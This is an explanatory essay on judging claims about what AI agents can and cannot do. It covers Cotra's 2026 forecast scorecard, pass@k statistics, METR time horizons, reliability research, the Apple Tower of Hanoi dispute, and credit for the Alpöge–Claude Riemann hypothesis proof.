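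The January post on Planned Obsolescence set the deadline at 11:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December. Friends of hers who understand AI well would judge tasks that would be hard to test directly. In a footnote, she added that if cost became an issue, the AI could spend about what it would cost to pay a person for the same work.

| Category | Easier task (80%) | By 13 August | Harder task (20%) | By 13 August |
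|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon or similar as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organize a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a fairly coherent four-minute video | Not quite | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
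| Making games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a game as good as one of two named favourites | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | "Beaten in spirit" |

The Olympiad forecast had the clearest wording. It named a public competition with its own problems and marking, so Cotra didn't have to judge the answers. People could have disagreed about which problem was "hardest", but several AI systems scored 42 out of 42, so the result didn't depend on which one it was.

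Scoring the Pokémon forecast took slightly more judgement. An AI model called Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, and Cotra thought a typical ten-year-old would take about as long. By her rough estimate, the model also used far less computing power than a child's brain. The January post hadn't mentioned that comparison, but the verdict didn't depend on it.

The party forecast describes the task in detail but still didn't resolve. Cotra thought that an agent might manage it if someone put more work into the scaffold, and paid more for computing, than a child's party is worth. Her January footnote partly addresses this by allowing the agent to spend what a human organizer would charge, but it doesn't specify how much work people may put into the scaffold. Nobody had publicly documented a successful attempt. The visual novel forecast had a similar problem. Several games on sale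 were advertised as almost entirely AI-made, but Cotra suspected that most had involved more human effort than the single paragraph of instructions her forecast allowed.

The mathematics paper divided people most. AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had verified them. Cotra thought at first that her forecast had clearly been proved wrong. Several people on X replied that agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper themselves. She agreed that this made the forecast ambiguous, but she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, so she called the forecast "beaten in spirit".

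Even a written forecast can exist in two versions. In the January post, the standard was a Slay the Spire 2 win rate comparable to a top player's. In August, it was a win rate comparable to that of a top player who had been playing for 50 hours, which is probably easier to meet. Agents fell short of both, so the difference didn't affect the result, but the scorer should use the exact January wording.

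Cotra did much of the scoring with two AI models, Fable and Sol, which gave different answers about the party. Fable's answer was that an AI had probably already organized one somewhere without anyone reporting it. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer, that it probably hadn't happened yet. Fable also answered at first that the four-minute video existed, but when Cotra asked for examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. The post gives the models' separate answers for only some of the forecasts, so readers can't calculate a kappa. Both models were also helping Cotra with the analysis, so they were less independent than two people who work without seeing each other's answers.

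The total depends on how one reads the doubtful cases. If only the clear successes count, AI had done two of the ten tasks by mid-August. Adding the visual novel makes three, and adding the party and the mathematics paper makes five. Cotra's odds implied about five by the end of the year, four easy and one hard. On the loosest count, AI had reached that number with more than four months to go, and on the strictest it was still three short. Cotra concluded that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. That is plausible, especially for mathematics, but it depends partly on how she resolved the doubtful cases.

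### When the exact test misses the point

Some people object that precise tests measure a claim's wording and miss what the speaker cared about. In the case of the mathematics paper, a scorer who insisted on the exact wording might mark the task "not done" because agents write badly, although the forecast was mainly about whether they could do original mathematics.

The objection is stronger when the speaker offered a failure as a symptom of a deeper limitation. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander understands Marcus to argue that the ridiculous mistakes of GPT models show that they can't model the world. Even a system that answered every question correctly might be using something like a giant lookup table. If that is what Marcus means, a list of corrected mistakes doesn't answer him.

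The scorer can answer much of this objection by scoring several readings side by side. For the mathematics paper, the loose reading is that an agent finds and proves a result good enough for a top journal, which agents had probably done by August. The strict reading is that an agent also writes the whole paper to the journal's standard without help, which nobody had shown an agent doing. A middle reading is that an agent writes a draft and a person improves the explanations. Cotra said she had been thinking about the mathematics, which supports the loose reading. She said this after the event, which would normally be a reason for caution, but the loose reading makes her own forecast look worse, because she had given the task only a 20% chance.

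Side-by-side scores can still mislead if people quote only the result they like. The scorer should choose the main reading before looking at the outcome and always report it first. Extra readings can't help with a claim like Searle's about understanding unless the speaker adds a testable consequence. Someone who thinks a model relies on a lookup table might predict, for instance, that it will do much worse on newly invented puzzles than on equally hard ones that have been online for years.

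## Telling "cannot" from "cannot reliably"

On the loose reading, one successful booking in ten attempts was enough to refute the holiday claim, while the strict reading required nine. An agent that succeeds eight times in ten therefore refutes the claim only on the loose reading. Such in-between results are common because an agent given the same task twice may take different steps and get a different result. A scorer can account for this variation by treating ability as a success rate, the probability *p* that an attempt succeeds.

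Two measures show what a given success rate means over several attempts. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all *k* succeed is pass^k. If the attempts are independent:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

Suppose an agent books a holiday correctly 80% of the time. Over eight independent attempts, the chance of at least one success (pass@8) is 1 − 0.2⁸, or more than 99.999%, while the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Someone who records eight attempts will almost certainly have a success to show, but a travel company that uses the agent for eight customers will probably get at least one booking wrong.

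A high pass@k is only useful if someone can tell which attempts worked and discard the rest. That is easy for code that has to pass a set of tests. It is harder for holiday bookings, since eight attempts with an 80% success rate would leave the customer with about six bookings. The formulas can also mislead when failures share a cause. If a hotel changes its booking form, all eight attempts may fail.

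### Eight successes in ten attempts

Testers can't observe *p* directly, so they have to estimate it from a limited number of attempts. For *n* attempts with *c* successes, Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give these estimates, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

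pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of eight successes in ten attempts. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten, and only one of them avoids both failures. The estimated pass^8 is therefore 1/45, or 2.2%. The estimated pass@8 is 100%, because any eight of the attempts include a success.

The 2.2% looks wrong beside the 17% from 0.8⁸. But 17% is the answer for an agent whose true rate is 80%, and eight successes in ten could also come from an agent with a rate of 60% or 95%. Milletarì and Kundu point out that putting the observed rate straight into *p*ᵏ gives too high an answer on average. For an agent with a true rate of 80%, that shortcut averages 29% over many ten-attempt tests. The formula with combinations averages the correct 17%, but no single test can produce that number:

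| Successes in ten attempts | How often this happens if the true rate is 80% | Estimated pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 32% | 0% |
| 8 | 30% | 2.2% |
| 9 | 27% | 20% |
| 10 | 11% | 100% |

Agarwal and colleagues interpret the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row will have a good experience, which is far too precise. With eight successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 44% to 97%, so pass^8 could be anywhere from 0.2% to 82%. One of their experiments has the same problem to a lesser degree. They had a customer-support agent check refund eligibility 16 times for each of several simulated customers. The estimated pass^8 was 50% for customers where the agent failed once and 23% for those where it failed twice.

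### What a run of failures or successes proves

By the calculation in the first section, an agent that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26% at 95% confidence, and 20 failures out of 20 lower the limit to 14%. Ten straight failures are therefore good evidence that an agent can't book holidays reliably, but showing that it succeeds less than once in ten attempts would take 29.

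The same arithmetic applies to successes. To show with 95% confidence that an agent is at least 90% reliable, a tester needs 29 successes in a row. For 99% reliability, the tester needs 299, and for 99.9%, 2,995. If the agent fails once, the tester needs 473 attempts in total to show 99% reliability.

A short test can easily misjudge whether an agent meets a threshold. An agent with a true success rate of 80% has a 38% chance of at least nine successes in ten attempts, but less than a 1% chance of at least 90 in 100. "Nine out of ten" is a good rule for settling a bet but a poor way to find out whether an agent is 90% reliable. To test reliability, the scorer should compare the whole confidence interval with the threshold and call the result undecided if the threshold falls inside it. Eight successes in ten would refute a claim that the agent succeeds less than 10% of the time, but would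 leave thresholds of 60% and 90% undecided.

### Half the tasks, or half the time?

An average success rate can hide big differences between tasks. Suppose one agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the rest, while another has a 50% chance on every task. Both average 50%, but their average chance of succeeding on all eight of eight attempts at a task (pass^8) is 50% for the first agent and 0.4% for the second. A customer could rely on the first agent after learning which tasks it can do.

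Real agents fall between these extremes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix reported faults in real software, for a total of 60,000 attempts. An agent using the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on an average run. Given five attempts at each problem, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. If its chance of success had been 34.4% on every problem, those figures would have been 88% and 0.5%. The claim that this agent "can't fix software faults" is therefore false for some faults and true for others, while for the rest the agent succeeds on only some attempts.

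Bjarnason and colleagues also found that scores from single runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the models' temperature to zero, which is supposed to make their answers less random, did not remove the variation. If a skeptic predicts that no agent will pass 65% on a benchmark and the best one scores 66% on a single run, the scorer should ask for more runs.

Running each task more times doesn't make up for having too few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. Treating the 400 results as if they came from 400 separate tasks made the margin of error almost three times too small.

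### METR's time horizons

Many claims that an agent cannot do something are about task length, such as the claim that it can fix a small bug but can't do a day's programming. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures this with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon.

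METR hires professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses an average of their successful times as the length of each task. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate *p* to the task's length *t*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means that its success rate falls faster each time the task length doubles. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

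The two horizons can be far apart. In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). A skeptic who said that month that agents couldn't do one-hour programming tasks would have been wrong by the 50% standard but right by the 80% standard.

The choice of tasks can also change the verdict. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes. A claim that GPT-5 couldn't do three-hour tasks at least half the time would have been right on the old set but wrong on the new one. The estimates below come from the larger set, and the last one is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

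| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model could already do most of METR's tasks, which left few hard ones to show where its limit was. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks. The statistical method also matters more when a model can do almost all the tasks. METR's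 *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe AI capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on programming tasks doesn't refute the claim that "agents can't do work that needs judgement".

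The difficulty of increasing the horizon by a given factor also depends on where it starts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls in the range where difficulty barely rises with task length, so small changes in the data can move the estimate a lot.

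### From 50% to 99%

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a way to calculate it in his 2025 paper *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a human would need. Its success rate then falls with task length the way radioactivity falls with time, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

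On this model, the horizon for any success rate *q* is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln *q* / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of it. GPT-5's original 50% horizon was 137 minutes, so its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes and its 99% horizon two minutes. Ord's explanation was that long tasks have many steps and agents are bad at recovering from a mistake at any of them.

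METR's measured 80% horizon for GPT-5 was 25 minutes, well short of 44. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted that his model was probably wrong, because Gus Hamilton had found that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Hamilton used a more flexible formula:

*p* = exp(−(λ*t*)ᵏ)

Here λ sets the overall risk of failure, and the exponent *k* (unrelated to the *k* in pass@k) sets how that risk changes during a task. If *k* is 1, the risk is constant, as in Ord's model. For AI agents *k* was about 0.6, which means that they fail more often on short tasks than Ord's model predicts and less often on long ones. With this value, GPT-5's 80% horizon would be about 21 minutes, close to METR's figure, but its 99% horizon would be seven seconds.

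The seven-second figure is only rough, because it depends on the choice of curve. The curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and, as Ord notes, gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. The existing data can't show which curve is right. A scorer who needs to know whether an agent can do a ten-minute task 99% of the time should therefore test the agent on that task, even though this could take 299 successful attempts.

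### Are agents becoming more reliable?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer agents are more dependable or only more capable. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, agents deal with simulated airline customers, and the team used only the 26 tasks that earlier researchers had checked for errors.

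Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were. They divided reliability into four dimensions:

- consistency, or whether an agent gets the same result each time
- robustness, or whether it copes with changes and faults
- predictability, or whether its confidence matches its results
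- safety, or whether it avoids breaking rules and how much harm it does when it breaks them

To measure consistency, they averaged (2*p* − 1)² across tasks, where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36 on that task. One that fails all five times scores 1, the maximum, so a high consistency score doesn't by itself mean that an agent can do the tasks.

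Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks that they had completed on another attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did worse when the same instruction was worded differently. Recent models were clearly better at judging how likely they were to succeed and at following rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

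These results support the claim that reliability has lagged behind ability, but not the claim that nothing has improved. The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a different scaffold could have produced quite different results. They also used an AI model to judge safety and describe their choice of measures as subjective. With only five attempts per task, the consistency figures are a better guide to an agent's average than to any one task.

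### Where to set the threshold

The interpretation depends first on the speaker's wording. One success disproves "No agent has ever booked a holiday", but it is only weak evidence against "You can't trust an agent to book a holiday", which is a claim about reliability. A bare "can't" is harder to interpret. In everyday speech, someone who makes one basketball shot in ten can't really shoot, but someone who makes six in ten can. When the text gives no other clue, a 50% success threshold is a reasonable main reading, with a stricter reading reported beside it.

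If the speaker compares agents with people, the scorer can use the human success rate on the same task as the threshold. Suppose 20 people try to book the same family holiday, with the same budget and time limit, and 17 get it right. The threshold is then 85%, although 20 people are too few to fix it exactly. Human rates can be surprisingly low. Ord estimates from METR's data that its professionals succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and a little over 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. A 99% threshold on those tasks would require far more of an agent than the professionals achieved.

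The human figures depend on who took part. METR's professionals were new to the tasks and had to work as fast as they could, so people who already knew the project would probably have done better. METR also calculates a task's length only from successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failures lengthened AI models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

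When the claim is about whether agents are good enough to use, the threshold depends on what a mistake costs. If a correct booking saves *B* and a wrong one costs *L*, using the agent pays off when:

*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*)

Suppose a correct booking saves $40 of someone's time and a wrong one costs $360. The agent must be right more than 90% of the time to be worth using, and one that is right 80% of the time loses $40 per booking on average. Now suppose a person checks every booking before paying. A correct booking then saves $30 and a wrong one wastes only $10 of time, so the threshold falls to 25% and the same agent is well worth using. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. Standards are much stricter for machines that can kill people, and the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic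 error per billion flight hours.

### Does "reliably" let skeptics off the hook?

Optimists sometimes complain that a skeptic who says "agents can't do this reliably" can never be proved wrong. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, the skeptic can ask for 99%, and then for 99.9%. Proving each higher rate takes about ten times as many attempts as the one before, so the skeptic could keep raising the threshold for a long time.

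The complaint is fair when "reliably" has no number attached, as in Gary Marcus's forecast that agents would be far from reliable in 2025. The scorer can fix this by choosing a number before looking at the results. Once "reliably" means 90%, 29 successes in a row refute the claim. If the skeptic then says the real standard was 99%, that is a new claim with a new date, and the old one still counts as wrong. The same applies to a skeptic who said "can't" and adds "reliably" after an agent succeeds.

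Optimists can also avoid being proved wrong by saying that an agent "can" do a task because it succeeded once in many attempts. They should have to report how many attempts it took. If an agent needed eight tries to book one holiday, that success refutes "agents can never do this", but a customer would still be better off booking the holiday themselves.

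## Crediting tools, scaffolds and human help

An agent that books a holiday needs a browser, a scaffold and perhaps a person to enter the card details. An optimist may credit the booking to the AI model, while a skeptic credits everything around it. To settle this, the scorer has to know what kind of system the original claim was about. There are four main possibilities:

| What the claim is about | What a fair test allows |
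|---|---|
| The bare model | A question and the model's written answer, with no tools |
| The model with general tools | A browser, a code interpreter, files and an all-purpose scaffold |
| A system built for the task | Any software and special training, but no human help during the run |
| A person working with a model | Any help, as long as the same people also try the task without the model |

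A claim about "AI agents" covers at least a model with general tools, since an agent has tools by definition. A claim about "language models" may be about the bare model, especially if the speaker adds "by themselves", as the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati does in his claims about planning.

The scorer can check whether a set-up is general by trying it unchanged on ten unrelated tasks. If it works only for holidays, because someone wrote instructions for particular hotel websites into the scaffold, it is a system built for the task.

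The score of a team of a person and a model needs to be compared with the person's score alone and with the model's score alone. Suppose travel agents plan 60% of holidays correctly on their own, a model plans 30%, and together they plan 80%. The model adds 20 percentage points to the travel agents' score, and the travel agents add 50 to the model's. These results refute "AI is no use for planning holidays" but not "AI can't plan most holidays without help".

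A success with little help also refutes claims that agents would fail even with more help. For example, if an agent books a holiday using an ordinary browser, the claim that even a purpose-built system couldn't do it is false. But a success by a purpose-built system doesn't refute the claim that an agent with an ordinary browser can't do it.

### Removing one part at a time

Researchers find out what each part of a system contributes by removing it and measuring the loss, which they call ablation. When the system can't run at all without a part, they can swap in a weaker version. Suppose a holiday agent makes 80 correct bookings in 100 attempts, and the scorer then tests four changes:

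| Change | Correct bookings | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent's notes file | 78 | 2 |
| Remove a program that checks dates and prices | 65 | 15 |
| Swap in last year's model | 20 | 60 |
| Remove the browser | 0 | 80 |

The loss of two bookings could easily be due to chance, because the margin of error on that comparison is about 11 bookings. The losses can't be shares of the credit, because they add up to 157, nearly twice the number of bookings. A booking that needs both the browser and the new model counts towards both losses.

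The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, gives each part a share of the credit, and the shares add up to the total. A part's share is its average contribution across every possible order of adding the parts. But when a success needs every part, the shares don't help someone judge what AI can do, because the model gets the same credit as every other part, including the browser.

A more useful rule is to credit the success to the whole combination, list the parts it needed, and credit the *improvement* to whatever was new. If the browser and scaffold were a year old and bookings started to succeed when a new model arrived, the model gets the credit for the improvement. In the hacking test described earlier, GPT-4 Turbo stayed the same and the Naptime scaffold was new, so the scaffold gets the credit for the jump from 5% to 71%. The result still refutes the claim that GPT-4 Turbo couldn't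 exploit most of those flaws, whatever scaffold it used.

The scorer needs a record of every human intervention, whether it comes from someone nearby or from remote staff like those who assist driverless taxis. The scorer can then replace the person with something simpler. For example, if the person only typed "keep going", a short script can do that. If the agent succeeds just as often with the script, it didn't need the person's judgement.

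### Apple's Tower of Hanoi experiment

A dispute about tools began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The study tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle without giving them tools. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

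To move ten disks, the player moves the top nine to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the nine back on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Three disks take seven moves, and ten take 1,023. The researchers could therefore make the puzzle longer by adding disks, without changing its rules. They ran each model 25 times on each size of puzzle, and a simulator checked every move. Any legal solution counted, even if it wasn't the shortest.

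The models did well on small towers, started to fail at seven or eight disks, and then solved almost none of the larger ones. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they were well under their output limit. Even putting the solution method in the instructions didn't help. The researchers called this a "complete accuracy collapse", and many critics of AI took it as proof that the models can't really reason.

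Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiment. (Lawsen credits an AI model, Claude Opus, with most of the writing.) One objection was that the full answers were too long for the models to write. Each move takes about ten tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, and the models could write at most 64,000, which is enough for 12 disks but not 13. Lawsen conceded that the models failed well before this limit, but argued that they were cutting their answers short, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

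That can't explain the failures at eight disks, where a full answer takes only about 2,550 tokens. In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues reported that the first illegal move in those puzzles typically came around move 40 of 255, so the models hadn't simply stopped early. The revised version also leaves out the towers with more than 12 disks.

Length may also explain some of the failures, because longer answers give more chances to slip. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would complete all 1,023 moves only 36% of the time. But accuracy on each move seems to have got worse as the towers grew. A typical first mistake at move 40 suggests an error rate of about 2.5% per move, which would spoil about half of all five-disk solutions, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models tested, solved five disks almost every time.

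The difficulty may be keeping track of the disks. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that put disk 5 on top of disk 3 at move 23 of a seven-disk puzzle, then reported at move 63 that it had finished, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tried to make tracking easier for Gemini 2.5 Pro by asking for a few moves at a time and restating the position in between. It still failed at around eight disks. When two copies of the model worked together, problems started at four disks, and the pair often got stuck in endless loops of legal moves.

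Lawsen's other main objection, that some of the puzzles were impossible, was clearly right. In River Crossing, actors and their talent agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three people, but Apple's researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve these puzzles. They removed the impossible puzzles from the revised version of their paper, but pointed out that models were already failing at three pairs. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 100 pairs across with a four-person boat. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty.

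Lawsen also asked several models for a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Lawsen reported "very high accuracy", but admitted to running too few trials for a firm result. Apple's researchers replied that such programs are probably in the models' training data, and that letting models use tools would show nothing about their reasoning. They compared using tools to a student wanting to use software in an exam on integration.

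The exam comparison works for claims about the bare model doing the steps itself, but less well against Lawsen's test, because the models wrote the program without tools and a computer only had to run it. A better way to tell memory from understanding would be to change the puzzle so that the textbook program fails, for instance by starting with the disks scattered over all three pegs.

Some later experiments trained models to use tools on puzzles like these. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes models that learned the Tower of Hanoi with an external memory and were then tested on taller towers than they had trained on. In another task, models with a search tool could follow connections through networks of 1,000 points. These systems were built for the task, so their successes don't refute a claim about the models Apple tested.

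| Claim about the reasoning models of mid-2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| They can't reliably write out all the moves for ten disks | Supported, for the models tested |
| They fail only because the full answer won't fit | Refuted at eight disks |
| They can't give a method for solving tall towers | Probably refuted, by a small test |
| They can't get six pairs across with a three-person boat | Void, because nobody can |
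| They can't reason | Not settled by four puzzles |

### Do hybrid systems prove the skeptics right?

Gary Marcus has long argued that AI should combine neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules, as algebra and ordinary computer programs do. Researchers call this combination hybrid or neurosymbolic. Language models are neural networks, so when one succeeds with the help of a symbolic tool, skeptics like Marcus can say they were right all along.

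AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for solving olympiad geometry problems, is a strong example for them. A neural network suggests an extra point or line to draw, and a symbolic engine works out what follows. If that doesn't produce a proof, the network suggests another. *AlphaGeometry2*, an essay in Marcus's newsletter, compares the symbolic core to theorem provers that people have been building since the late 1950s. Marcus (2024), in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, made the same case for AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a symbolic program checks.

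Google DeepMind's ablation shows that AlphaGeometry needed both its symbolic engine and its neural network. On 30 olympiad problems, the symbolic engine solved 14 by itself and 25 with the network's suggestions, while the language model GPT-4 solved none by itself. Marcus is right that the symbolic engine was essential, but symbolic provers had existed for decades, so the network deserves most of the credit for the 11 extra problems.

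In July 2025, Marcus's *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* extended the argument to language models that can run code. An anonymous commenter in the Hacker News thread *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* replied that if giving a model Python counts as a win for Marcus, AI companies have been "winning" since 2022.

A better answer from optimists is that choosing and using a tool is part of the ability. Something other than the calculator has to decide which sum to do, and people still say that an accountant who uses a spreadsheet can do accounts. A scorer can test how much of this work the model does by, for example, giving it ten tools, only two of them useful, with no hint about which to use and an occasional false result. If the model still succeeds, it deserves credit for choosing the tools and checking what they return. It doesn't deserve credit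 for choosing the calculator if a programmer wrote "now use the calculator" into the scaffold.

What each side said beforehand also matters. *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* called for "hybrid models" in 2022, before AlphaGeometry, so Marcus deserves credit for expecting such combinations to work. The claim that they are *necessary* has held up less well, at least in olympiad mathematics. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores from language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a symbolic prover. Marcus's 2024 essay also predicted that generative AI would "soon flame out", though not disappear completely, and more than two years later it hasn't flamed out.

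The definition of neurosymbolic AI is also a problem. Scientific American calls it "blurry" and quotes Marcus describing the field as "a very large universe". If almost any useful system counts, the success of one is weak evidence for his view. A language model with Python that counts as a hybrid when it succeeds must also count as one when it fails. Marcus can't credit the symbolic tool for a success and then blame the language model for the same system's failure, unless he said in advance which combinations he expected to work.

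The same rule applies to optimists. Someone who said neural networks would never need symbolic parts gets no point for AlphaGeometry, but someone who predicted that language models would learn to use calculators and write code gets a point for the models that now do.

### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about a function that helps mathematicians estimate how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. It states that all the function's zeros of a certain kind lie on one line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

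Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge set the two of them to work on a combination of two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the right setting for the full problem. Claude then produced dozens of steps that amazed him, and "far outpaced" him near the end. Anthropic benefits when Claude gets the credit, so Alpöge isn't a neutral witness. But he was also giving up part of the credit for such a famous result, which makes his account more believable.

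Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, emphasized Alpöge's guidance and concluded that current AI could not have found the proof alone. An earlier attempt, which Anthropic asked Claude to make that summer, gives this conclusion some support. According to TechSpot, the human input was mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 copies of itself to explore approaches and check the work. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it improved a known result about how many of the zeros lie on the critical line. The paper reporting that result names Claude as its author and credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the work.

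More than Alpöge's contribution changed between the two attempts, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. Alpöge's timeline starts with an announcement by OpenAI on 6 October, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported later that month on an AI proof of a weaker version. A cleaner test would give one copy of a model only the problem, another copy the two ideas from the simplified setting, and a third Alpöge's full plan. The model would have to date from before the proof came out, or it might reproduce the answer from its training data.

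Lean's part is easier to describe. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the day after its release. Volunteers compiled the code, used two programs to confirm that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and ran several independent proof checkers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) also reported that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. These checks show that the proof is correct, but they don't show who came up with its ideas.

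Marcus argues that the solution depended heavily on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years. He is right about confirming the solution. Nobody could have checked the written versions in a day, since they ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). It is less clear how much Lean helped Claude and Alpöge *find* the argument, and testing that would mean repeating the search without Lean.

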